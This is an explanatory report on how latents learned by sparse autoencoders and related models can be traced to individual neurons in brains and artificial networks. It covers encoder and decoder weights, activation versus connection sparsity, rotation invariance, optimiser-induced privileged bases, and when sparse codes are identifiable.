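# Tracing learned latent features to individual neurons, and whether sparsity helps

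## What does it mean to trace a latent feature to neurons?

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model computes to summarise the joint activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists fit such models to recordings of nerve cells, and researchers who study artificial neural networks fit them to the activity of a network's units, which they also call neurons. A latent is often easier to interpret than the neurons behind it. For example, one latent may follow an animal's position, while another is active almost only on text in Arabic script. Tracing a latent means working out which neurons it depends on or stands for, and how strongly. Inspecting the model's weights answers only part of this question, because people who ask which neurons make up a latent can mean at least five different things.

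### From neurons to latents and back

The activities of N neurons at one moment form a list of N numbers, the activity vector x. An encoder converts x into the values of the latents, z. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activities and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A decoder converts z into x̂, a reconstruction of x. It multiplies each latent's value by that latent's N decoder weights, one per neuron, and adds up the resulting lists. One can picture a latent's decoder weights as an arrow in the N-dimensional space of possible activity vectors.

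A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder that training adjusts together, so that the reconstruction is close to x while only a few latents are active at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the following version to a small language model:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E holds the encoder weights, with one row per latent, and D holds the decoder weights, with one column per latent. The vectors b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values. The second term drives most latents to zero.

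That penalty has a side effect: it also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and kept only the k largest values instead:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder stays the same, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses a TopK encoder for the same reason.

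The coordinates of x are not always neurons. Bricken and colleagues recorded 512 units, which researchers normally call neurons, in the MLP layer of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models). Gao and colleagues trained on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. A latent of the residual stream has weights on coordinates of that total, so tracing it to neurons takes a further step.

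Consider four neurons whose activity depends on three outside factors, s, d and r:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d,  x₃ = s,  x₄ = r

Neurons 1 and 2 follow an illustration by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where s is a signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. Over ten moments, s equals 2 four times and is otherwise 0. The factor d equals 1 in two of those four moments and in one of the other six. The factor r equals 2 in two of the four moments with s, once with d and once without, and is 0 the rest of the time. An autoencoder with two latents and no offsets could have these weights:

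| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, encoder | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 1, decoder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Latent 2, encoder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2, decoder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Latent 1 then equals s and latent 2 equals d. Given those latents, the decoder weights minimize the squared error over the ten moments. When all three factors are present, the activity vector is (3, 1, 2, 2). The encoder's weighted sums are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1, so z = (2, 1). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 1, 0.5) + 1 × (1, 1, 0, 0) = (3, 1, 2, 1), which is wrong only for neuron 4. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would keep only the larger latent, z = (2, 0), and the reconstruction would worsen to (2, 0, 2, 1).

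### Superposition and neurons that respond to several things

The example has fewer latents than neurons, but SAEs for language models usually have more. Bricken and colleagues fitted up to 131,072 latents to their 512 neurons because of the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks can store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in activity space. A feature here is some property of the input, such as being in French.

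Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, share the number h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear read-out recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.05, this read-out misses about 5 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear read-out misses half, however rare the features are. Features that are rarely present can therefore share a number with little error, as long as the read-out is nonlinear.

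*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes two opposing influences on whether features align with neurons. Some representations have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the data make features more likely to align with certain axes. When those axes are neurons, a feature may have a neuron to itself. Superposition makes this less likely, because the model represents more features than it has neurons.

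Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and they mention another in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are only weak evidence for superposition, though. Shi and colleagues take two features that occupy one neuron each and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features, and rotating back separates the features without loss. Neuron 1 in the example is also polysemantic, even though there are only three factors for four neurons.

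Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reported such cells in the prefrontal cortex in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. In *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, an MIT article about the study, co-author Earl Miller recalls many cells that did not fit the traditional scheme of "one message per neuron". *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes primate prefrontal cells that do fit it, responding only to a number or only to a decision, alongside cells that combine the two. Dopamine neurons can encode both the value and the salience of a stimulus, and Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls such neurons polysemantic.

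The argument for superposition is that many features can fit into few neurons if each feature is rarely present, whereas the argument for mixed selectivity concerns downstream read-out. Nonlinear mixtures spread the activity for different task conditions over more dimensions, so a simple linear read-out can tell more combinations apart. Mixing can also make the individual variables harder to recover, as it did in a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma that Shi and colleagues cite. In that analysis every variable has a value on every trial, but an SAE relies on most features being absent most of the time, so success with one kind of mixture doesn't guarantee success with the other.

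### Five questions behind one

Latent 1 in the example equals the factor s exactly, a closer match than we can expect in practice. Even so, there are five different answers to which neurons make it up.

| Question about latent 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons does the encoder read? (encoder weight) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Which neurons does the decoder write to? (decoder weight) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
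| Which neurons correlate with it? (correlation over the ten moments) | 0.94 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Which neurons change it when altered? (effect of silencing each at (3, 1, 2, 2)) | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Which neurons does the real factor drive? | yes | no | yes | no |

The encoder reads s by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. Neuron 2 contains nothing of s and gets weight only because it cancels the disturbance. Neuron 3 is a perfect copy of s but gets no weight, because the encoder can recover s without it. Haufe and colleagues give a noisier example with two measurement channels and two experimental conditions. The conditions differ only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the second. Adding the second channel raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92 by removing noise that the channels share. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of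 Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its weights before interpreting them, on the grounds that raw weights often fall on sources with no relevant signal. Neuroscientists call the step from activity to variable "decoding", so the decoding weights in this literature correspond to an SAE's encoder weights.

**Writing.** Decoder weights describe how a latent shows up in the neurons. Haufe and colleagues call these weights an activation pattern. For a linear model that has only encoder weights, they compute the pattern by multiplying those weights by the covariance matrix of the neurons and then by the inverse covariance matrix of the latents. For latent 1 this gives 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, the same as the decoder weights. In trained SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder weights are clearly different. A replication that appeared alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues found a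 median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction. A latent can also write to many neurons. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues examined has decoder weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three with the largest magnitude are negative.

**Correlating.** Computing a correlation requires no access to the model's weights, but it also picks up neurons that merely tend to be active at the same time as the latent. Neuron 2 correlates with latent 1 because d often coincides with s. Bricken and colleagues still preferred correlations for checking whether a latent simply duplicates a neuron. In rare cases, they found a similar neuron through correlation but not through the largest decoder weight, possibly because neurons differ in their range of activity. The neuron most correlated with the Arabic-script latent responds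 to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

**Altering.** The effect of silencing a neuron depends on the neurons' activity at the time. When d is 1, silencing neuron 2 raises latent 1 from 2 to 3. When d is 0, neuron 2 is already silent, so silencing it does nothing, despite the encoder weight of −1. A TopK encoder adds indirect effects because only k latents can be active at once. With k = 1, latent 2 is off at (3, 1, 2, 2). Silencing neuron 1 turns off the active latent and so switches latent 2 on, although latent 2 has no encoder weight on neuron 1. In a living brain, neurons also act on each other. If neuron 3 excited neuron 1, stimulating neuron 3 would raise latent 1 even if latent 1 had no encoder weight on neuron 3.

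Which neurons a real factor **drives** is a fact about the system under study, whether or not anyone fits a model. The factor s drives neurons 1 and 3. The decoder also writes to neuron 4, because r appears only together with s and has no latent of its own. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise for recorded neurons. It treats each neuron's activity as a function of the factors and takes the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the activities with respect to the factors. An entry of zero means that the factor does not drive the neuron. Since this matrix can't be observed directly, the paper estimates it by inverting the Jacobian of its encoder. The estimate is only as good as the assumptions that let the encoder recover the factors.

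Most people who ask about tracing a feature to neurons probably mean driving, which is also the question that assumes the most. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) build a theory for brains and artificial networks on the premise that latent variables generate the data, which they concede is somewhat controversial. Ba also asks whether the components that sparse autoencoders extract from nerve cells are the true ones.

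### Tracing a latent and tracing an output

All five questions start from a latent. Many published results instead start from a network's output and trace it to the set of internal units that produced it, which researchers call a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) states a result of this kind in its title. The two tasks can lead to completely different neurons. If a later layer in the example computes y = x₃ + x₄, the output traces to neurons 3 and 4, but the encoder of latent 1 reads neither of them.

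Counts of latents and counts of neurons are not comparable either. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues of how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. This is good evidence that latents give a shorter description of the output than neurons do, but it doesn't show how many neurons each latent draws on, which could be a handful or several hundred.

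### What the answer is for

Haufe and colleagues contrast two users of brain recordings. A surgeon has to know where she can cut without damaging a function, so she needs to know what the real factor drives and what happens when cells stop firing. If she relied on encoder weights, she might remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function, like neuron 2, and overlook tissue that does. An engineer building a brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into messages or commands, mainly needs accurate values of the latent, so the encoder weights are the right guide and neuron 2 is well worth recording.

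Which neurons are relevant depends on the purpose. An experimenter who wants to shift a latent by stimulating cells needs the neurons that change the latent when altered. Someone comparing a latent with anatomy, for example to see whether it belongs to one brain region or cell type, needs the neurons that the latent drives. Schneider and colleagues describe mapping latent factors to neurons as an open challenge for the field.

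In artificial networks, the usual aim is to check a computation. Bricken and colleagues write that a good set of latents would let researchers, among other things, measure a feature's contribution to a layer's output on a given input, monitor the network for a feature, and change the network's behaviour by changing a feature's value. None of these requires a short list of neurons, because researchers can use the latent and its decoder weights directly. The neurons matter when someone doubts the latent itself. An SAE is a separate model that researchers fit to a trained network, and the network computes with its neurons, so they can test an account of a latent in terms of neurons on the network's own parts.

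## Which kind of sparsity limits how many neurons a latent uses?

Only connection sparsity limits how many neurons a latent uses. A latent has this property when it has non-zero weights to few neurons. The usual training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reward connection sparsity. SAEs are named for activation sparsity, which means that few of their latents are active at any one time.

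### Measuring activation sparsity

Neuroscientists often measure activation sparsity with the Treves-Rolls index. For n activities r₁ to rₙ, none of them negative, it is the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares:

a = (Σr / n)² / (Σr² / n)

The index is 1 if all activities are equal and 1/n if only one differs from zero. If every activity is either zero or the same value, the index is the fraction that are active, so 0.2 means 20 percent are active. Low values mean sparse activity, although some papers, such as *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, report 1 minus the index.

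The n activities can come from all latents at one moment (population sparseness) or from one latent at n moments (lifetime sparseness), and the two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that 100 latents are silent at 99 of 100 moments and all equally active at the remaining one. Each latent has a lifetime index of 0.01, but the index across latents at the active moment is 1. If instead one latent is equally active at all 100 moments and the other 99 are always silent, the index across latents is 0.01 at every moment, but the active latent has a lifetime index of 1. A TopK encoder limits how many latents are active at each moment, but not how often each one is active.

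The same index applies to nerve cells. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed 68 images to macaques and recorded cells in the temporal visual cortex that respond mainly to faces. The average lifetime index was 0.65. It fell to 0.33 when they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate, so the result depends heavily on whether spontaneous firing counts as activity. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* imaged many cells at once in the primary visual cortex of macaques and reported much sparser activity. A given natural image drove only about 0.5 percent of cells above half of their maximal response.

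### Measuring connection sparsity

For a latent with weights w₁ to w_N on N neurons, the effective number of neurons is

N_eff = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴

This equals N times the Treves-Rolls index of the squared weights. It is 1 if a single neuron has all the weight and N if all weights have the same magnitude. Latent 1 in the four-neuron example has encoder weights 1, −1, 0 and 0, which give 2² / 2 = 2. Its decoder weights, 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, give 2.25² / 2.0625, or about 2.5. Because the two results differ, a neuron count is hard to interpret unless we know which set of weights it describes.

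The formula largely discounts a long tail of small values. One weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.1 give an effective number of about 3.9, although the 99 small weights account for about half of the sum of squares. The effective number also depends on the units, because doubling the scale on which one neuron's activity is recorded doubles that neuron's decoder weight.

Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used this measure to follow a model during training. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a probabilistic model in which one set of weights connects latents and visible units in both directions. Their model had 400 latents, and its visible units were the 784 pixels of images of handwritten digits. During training, the effective number of pixels per latent fell to about 80, roughly a tenth of the total, without any penalty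 on the weights. Each latent came to represent a small stroke. When the model generated a digit, about 20 latents were strongly active and about 240 were silent.

Tubiana and Monasson then added penalties that made the model's weights even sparser, and its activations became less sparse. The number of strongly active latents rose roughly in inverse proportion to the fraction of weights in use. This makes sense if smaller strokes cover less of a digit, so that each digit needs more of them. Neuroscientists have since fitted machines of this kind to recordings of zebrafish brains.

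### The rotation argument

Activation sparsity doesn't imply connection sparsity either, as a short calculation shows. The SAE objective without offsets is ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Let Q be a rotation of the N-dimensional space of activity vectors, meaning any matrix that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. We replace each activity vector x by Qx and the decoder D by QD, and leave the latents z unchanged.

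Rotating both the data and the decoder by Q leaves the error term unchanged, because ‖Qx − QDz‖ = ‖Q(x − Dz)‖ = ‖x − Dz‖. The penalty is also unchanged, because it contains neither x nor D. Many SAEs also fix the length of each latent's list of decoder weights at 1, and rotation preserves that length. Replacing E with EQᵀ and the offset b with Qb gives the same latents as before, because EQᵀ(Qx − Qb) = E(x − b). Every solution for the original data therefore has a counterpart for the rotated data, with the same loss and the same latents active on every input, so the counterpart of the best solution is the best solution for the rotated data.

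In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) rewrites the problem in a way that leads to the same conclusion. Dorrell solves for the best decoder and offset and substitutes them back into the objective, leaving only the latents to optimize. The data enter this objective only through XᵀX, where the columns of X are the mean-subtracted activity vectors. This matrix contains the dot product of the activity at every pair of moments, and a rotation Q doesn't change it, because (QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀX. The best latents therefore depend on how similar the population's activity is at different moments, but not on which neurons make it similar.

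A latent's weights can spread across every neuron. Suppose there are 64 neurons and 64 latents, and each latent writes to a different neuron with weight 1. At each moment four latents are active, each with the value 1. Let Q be a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose columns are all at right angles to each other, divided by 8 so that each column has length 1. Every latent now writes to all 64 neurons with a weight of 0.125 or −0.125. For each latent, the sum of squared weights is still 64 × 1/64 = 1, but the sum of fourth powers falls from 1 to 64 × 1/4096 = 1/64, so the effective number of neurons rises from 1 to 64.

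| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents at one moment | 4 of 64 | 4 of 64 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the latents' values | 4 | 4 |
| Decoder weights of one latent | one of 1, the rest 0 | 64 of ±0.125 |
| Effective number of neurons | 1 | 64 |
| Active neurons at one moment | 4 of 64 | usually 40 of 64 |

An SAE's latents follow the orientation of the data, so the SAE itself neither spreads them over many neurons nor gathers them onto a few. If a network's features lie along single neurons, its SAE latents will too. When latents do use few neurons, the activation penalty can't have produced that result, so it is evidence about the network or about some other part of the method.

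Rotating the latents, unlike rotating the neurons, changes the sparsity penalty. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts sparse dictionaries with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions that capture the most variance. The PCA loss is the same for any rotation of the latents within those directions, but the loss of a sparse model is not. For example, rotating the latents (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum that the penalty acts on from 1 to 1.41. Activation sparsity therefore helps determine what the latents are, but the data still determine how they are distributed over neurons.

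### A hippocampal autoencoder with overlapping weights

A simulation of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, shows how sparse activity and overlapping weights can occur together. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained autoencoders on images of 10,000 random views from each of four virtual environments. The middle layer had 1,000 ReLU units. They call these units neurons, but in this report's terms they are latents because they summarise the image.

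Amil and colleagues added a term proportional to ‖I − ZᵀZ‖ instead of penalising the latents' values. Z holds the activity of all latents on a batch of images, so ZᵀZ measures how strongly each pair of latents is active together. The term is smallest when the latents' activity doesn't overlap and all latents contribute equally. For comparison, they trained "dense" autoencoders without this term and stopped both kinds of training at the same reconstruction error.

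Most latents in the sparse autoencoder were active in only one or two patches of the environment, much like hippocampal place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Many latents in the dense autoencoder were active almost everywhere. A linear read-out recovered position about equally well from either. Amil and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder's latents had overlapping decoder weights, even though their activity was nearly uncorrelated. The dense autoencoder's decoder weights were orthogonal, meaning that different latents' weights were at right angles.

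This is probably because each sparse latent represents a small group of similar views. With only one latent switched on, the decoder produced an image very similar to a training image. Views of the same arena have a lot in common, so the decoder may still have to produce much of the same image for latents that are never active together.

The experiment is good evidence that uncorrelated activity doesn't require separate weights, but it doesn't show how many units each latent writes to. Two latents could overlap on a handful of units, while the 64 latents in the Hadamard example are exactly orthogonal and each use every neuron. The experiment's weights also lead to 6,400 units inside the decoder, not to recorded nerve cells.

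### What makes individual neurons matter

If nothing distinguished the neurons' axes from other directions, a latent would use few neurons only by coincidence. Several things can give the neurons a privileged basis, but only some of them also reduce the number of neurons per latent.

Element-wise nonlinearities apply the same function to each neuron separately, so the result depends on the axes. Take the vector (1, −1) and a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71). Adjusting the neighbouring weights therefore cannot compensate for a rotation of an MLP layer's activity. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested a trained image classifier by applying a random rotation to the first layer's values before the nonlinearity, and concluded that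 the network's basis is not arbitrary.

This doesn't mean that different networks end up with the same neurons. The same paper matched neurons between pairs of separately trained networks and, except in the narrowest ones, found lower correlations than between pairs of untrained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used randomly rotated axes as the baseline instead and found that networks with different architectures and training data agree better than chance. Both findings can be true, because trained networks may agree on their neurons more than a random rotation would allow without agreeing closely. A nonlinearity doesn't give each feature its own neuron either. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues writes to many neurons, even though those neurons all pass through a ReLU.

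**Optimisers** can single out axes even where the architecture doesn't. The standard example is a transformer's residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to through weight matrices that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore expected a feature to contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of the d coordinates, which for 64 coordinates is the 0.125 of the Hadamard example. But in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activity at random.

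Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation layers and rounding errors as causes, so they suspected Adam, the optimiser. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the coordinates, its steps rotate with them. Adam's path depends on the axes in which the parameters are stored, because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's own gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent moves parallel to (3, 1), whereas Adam's first step is parallel to (1, 1). If we rotated the axes so that the gradient lay along one of them, Adam's first step would be parallel to the gradient.

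Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent and momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the extreme coordinates in this small model. It is weaker evidence about features, because a few coordinates can have extreme values without any interpretable latent aligning with a single coordinate. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early signs that SAE latents line up with these coordinates.

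Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorted nine optimisers by whether their steps rotate with the coordinates. The steps of gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step size do, while those of ordinary Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor do not. The rotations act on the inner dimension that two multiplied matrices share, such as the query and key weights of an attention head, and leave their product unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by such a rotation. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent.

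Many SAEs are trained with Adam, which limits the rotation argument a little. The argument holds for the best solution, but Adam may stop at a different one if the data are rotated.

**Noise that is separate for each neuron** has a similar effect in statistical models of recorded activity. Models that assume independent noise divide the error on each neuron by that neuron's noise variance, so the total error depends on the axes. For example, if two neurons have independent noise with variances 1 and 9, a 45-degree rotation makes both variances 5 and gives the noises a covariance of 4 or −4, so a model that assumes independent noise no longer fits.

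However, if all neurons have Gaussian noise of the same size, we are back at the plain squared error, which rotation doesn't change. The sparse coding model in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) has this form. The noise must also belong to the neurons that the model is meant to explain. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025) uses latents that behave like spiking cells, with independent Poisson noise and a penalty on firing. This singles out the latents' axes but not the input's, because the reconstruction term is still a squared error. Even the right kind of noise only separates activity that neurons share from each neuron's private fluctuations. It doesn't push any weight towards zero, so a latent may still use every neuron.

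**Non-negativity** can force weights to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activity by Dz, as an SAE does, but requires every entry of D and z to be zero or more, so one latent can't cancel another's contribution. In an exact fit, a latent that is active while a neuron is silent must therefore have zero weight on that neuron.

In the four-neuron example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and x₃ = s. A model with signed weights could use s and s + d as two of its latents and reconstruct neuron 2 by subtracting s from s + d. The latent s would then have a weight of −1 on neuron 2, which it doesn't drive, and zero weight on neuron 1, even though s drives that neuron. Non-negative factorisation excludes this solution because s is sometimes present while neuron 2 is silent. The method depends on such silences, so it helps much less when neurons fire constantly. Uniqueness theorems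 address the separate question of whether only one factorisation fits.

Non-negative firing may also shape the brain's code. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) considers neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of independent factors plus an offset that keeps it from going negative. It proves that the arrangement with the least energy, measured as the average squared activity, has at most one factor per neuron. Suppose two factors, s₁ and s₂, are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Two neurons with activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 use 2 units of energy each, or 4 in total. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, the neurons instead carry (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each of these mixtures can fall to −√2 because both factors can be at their extremes together, so each neuron needs an offset of √2, and the total energy rises to 6.

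The result depends on which combinations of values occur. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each neuron to encode a single factor in models of this type, and notes that ReLU and weight decay play similar roles in machine learning. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues further that such constraints can align single cells with a computation closely enough to reveal the algorithm. That may be true of some cells, but Rigotti and colleagues reported mixed selectivity, which shows that it isn't true of all.

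**Penalties on weights** are the most direct way to get connection sparsity, provided that they treat each weight separately. In the 64-neuron example, the sum of a latent's absolute weights is 1 before the rotation and 64 × 0.125 = 8 after it, so penalising that sum favours the latent with one neuron. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, so penalising it favours neither. Some SAEs penalise the length of each latent's decoder vector, but Dorrell shows that this leads to the same solutions as fixing the length, up to scaling.

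Ordinary PCA typically gives every neuron some weight in every component. Sparse PCA limits how many neurons each component uses by penalising the absolute weights or capping the number that may differ from zero, but its components capture somewhat less variance. Tubiana and Monasson used a related penalty, which sums a latent's absolute weights and raises the total to a power x. When x is above 1, this penalises latents with large total weight most strongly, so latents use more similar numbers of inputs. Weight-sparse transformers extend the idea from a separate summary model to the language model's own weights.

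A penalty can also make the list of neurons too short. In the four-neuron example, an encoder can compute s as x₁ − x₂, with absolute weights that sum to 2, or as x₃, with a weight of 1. A penalty on encoder weights favours x₃. The encoder's effective number is then 1, although s drives both neuron 1 and neuron 3.

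## When do the data determine which neurons belong to a latent?

Fitting a latent-variable model to neural activity always returns some set of latents, but another set with weights on different neurons may fit the data just as well. A model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave a single solution, up to ambiguities that we can state in advance. To trace latents to neurons, we need to know whether those ambiguities affect which neurons have weight on each latent.

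### Different latents that fit equally well

We can reorder the latents, or double a latent's values and halve its decoder weights, without changing the reconstruction. These two ambiguities are harmless because each latent's weights keep their proportions, so its effective number of neurons stays the same.

Mixing the latents is more serious. If M is any invertible matrix, the latents Mz with the decoder DM⁻¹ give the same reconstruction as z with D. Extra latents create further alternatives. In the four-neuron example, where x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d, x₃ = s and x₄ = r, all of these solutions have the same squared error over the ten moments:

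| Latents | Decoder weights on neurons 1 to 4 | Active latents, summed over the ten moments |
|---|---|---|
| s and d | s: 1, 0, 1, 0.5; d: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7 |
| s and s + d | s: 0, −1, 1, 0.5; s + d: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 9 |
| "s alone", "d alone" and "s with d" | s alone: 2, 0, 2, 1; d alone: 1, 1, 0, 0; s with d: 3, 1, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the solution with s + d, which non-negative factorisation excluded earlier, the latent s has the same values as in the first solution but different decoder weights. So a latent can match a real factor perfectly and still point to the wrong neurons, because its decoder weights depend on the model's other latents.

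The solution with three latents splits s in two. One latent is active when s occurs alone, and another when s and d occur together. Activation sparsity favours this solution because only one latent is active at a time. If we scale each latent's decoder weights to length 1, the sum of the latents' values also falls, from 16.2 in the solution with s and d to 15.2. A preference for sparse activity helps us choose between s and s + d, but it can favour the wrong answer when the model has more latents than it needs.

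### When a sparse code is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the data determine the latents up to order and scale. Each activity vector must be exactly x = Dz, with at most k of the m latents nonzero. No two different codes this sparse may give the same x (the spark condition), and the data must contain enough varied examples of every combination of k latents. Any other decoder with m latents that reconstructs all the data exactly, with at most k active at a time, then differs from D only in the order and scale of its latents.

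The proof is short for k = 1. Each latent occurs alone in some activity vector, which is parallel to that latent's decoder weights. Any other decoder that fits the data must also reconstruct this vector from one latent, so one of its latents has parallel weights. Two of the original latents can't match the same latent in the other decoder, because their weights would then be parallel, which would violate the spark condition.

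For k = 2, the activity vectors with the same two active latents span a plane. With enough examples of each pair, pairs of latents in the rival decoder must span the same planes. The plane of latents 1 and 2 meets the plane of latents 1 and 3 only along the line through latent 1's weights, so the data determine that latent's direction. A lemma extends this argument to larger k.

But uniqueness depends on the assumed m and k. If we leave out neuron 4, the data in the four-neuron example satisfy the conditions for m = 3 and k = 1, and the unique solution is the three split latents. With m = 2 and k = 2, both latents can be active at once, so sparsity doesn't favor s and d over their mixtures. The theorem shows that no other code with the same m and k fits the data, but it can't show that the data arose that way.

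The theorem's guarantee also requires a lot of data. With 64 latents and four active at a time, there are 635,376 possible combinations of active latents. If the latents' values are random, five examples of each combination are enough, or about 3.2 million examples. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, which is a modest size for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Recovery may succeed with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

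*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several assumptions. The data can contain a small amount of noise, and the error in the recovered weights grows at most in proportion to it. The data also don't need to include every combination of latents. Suppose we arrange 100 latents in a 10-by-10 grid, and each example activates only latents from a single row or column. These 20 combinations are enough, although the theorem still requires more than 10¹⁴ examples of each.

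Part of the guarantee holds even if the model has too many latents. Fitting 110 latents in the grid example still recovers at least 90 of the original 100. This is useful for SAEs, because nobody knows the right number of latents in advance. But the guarantee shrinks with every extra latent and is gone by 200, twice the right number, and researchers often don't know the right number to within a factor of two.

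None of these theorems limits how many neurons a latent uses. Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with small patches of natural images. Sparse coding of such patches usually produces latents with localised, striped patterns of weights. If researchers first replace the pixels with half as many random mixtures of the pixels, the learned decoder weights look random, but correlating the latents' activity with the original pixels recovers the striped patterns. The latents are the same as before, but each now spreads over all the inputs, as we would expect from the rotation argument.

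### What an SAE's encoder can compute

The theorems apply to any method that finds exact sparse codes. An SAE's encoder computes all latents in one pass instead of searching for the best code for each input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such an encoder isn't expressive enough to learn the usual sparse coding solutions, which are the only ones with a practical theory of identifiability.

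For example, suppose three latents write to two neurons, with decoder weights (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same weights, followed by a ReLU. If only latent 1 is present, with value 1, the weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the encoder correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If latents 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true values.

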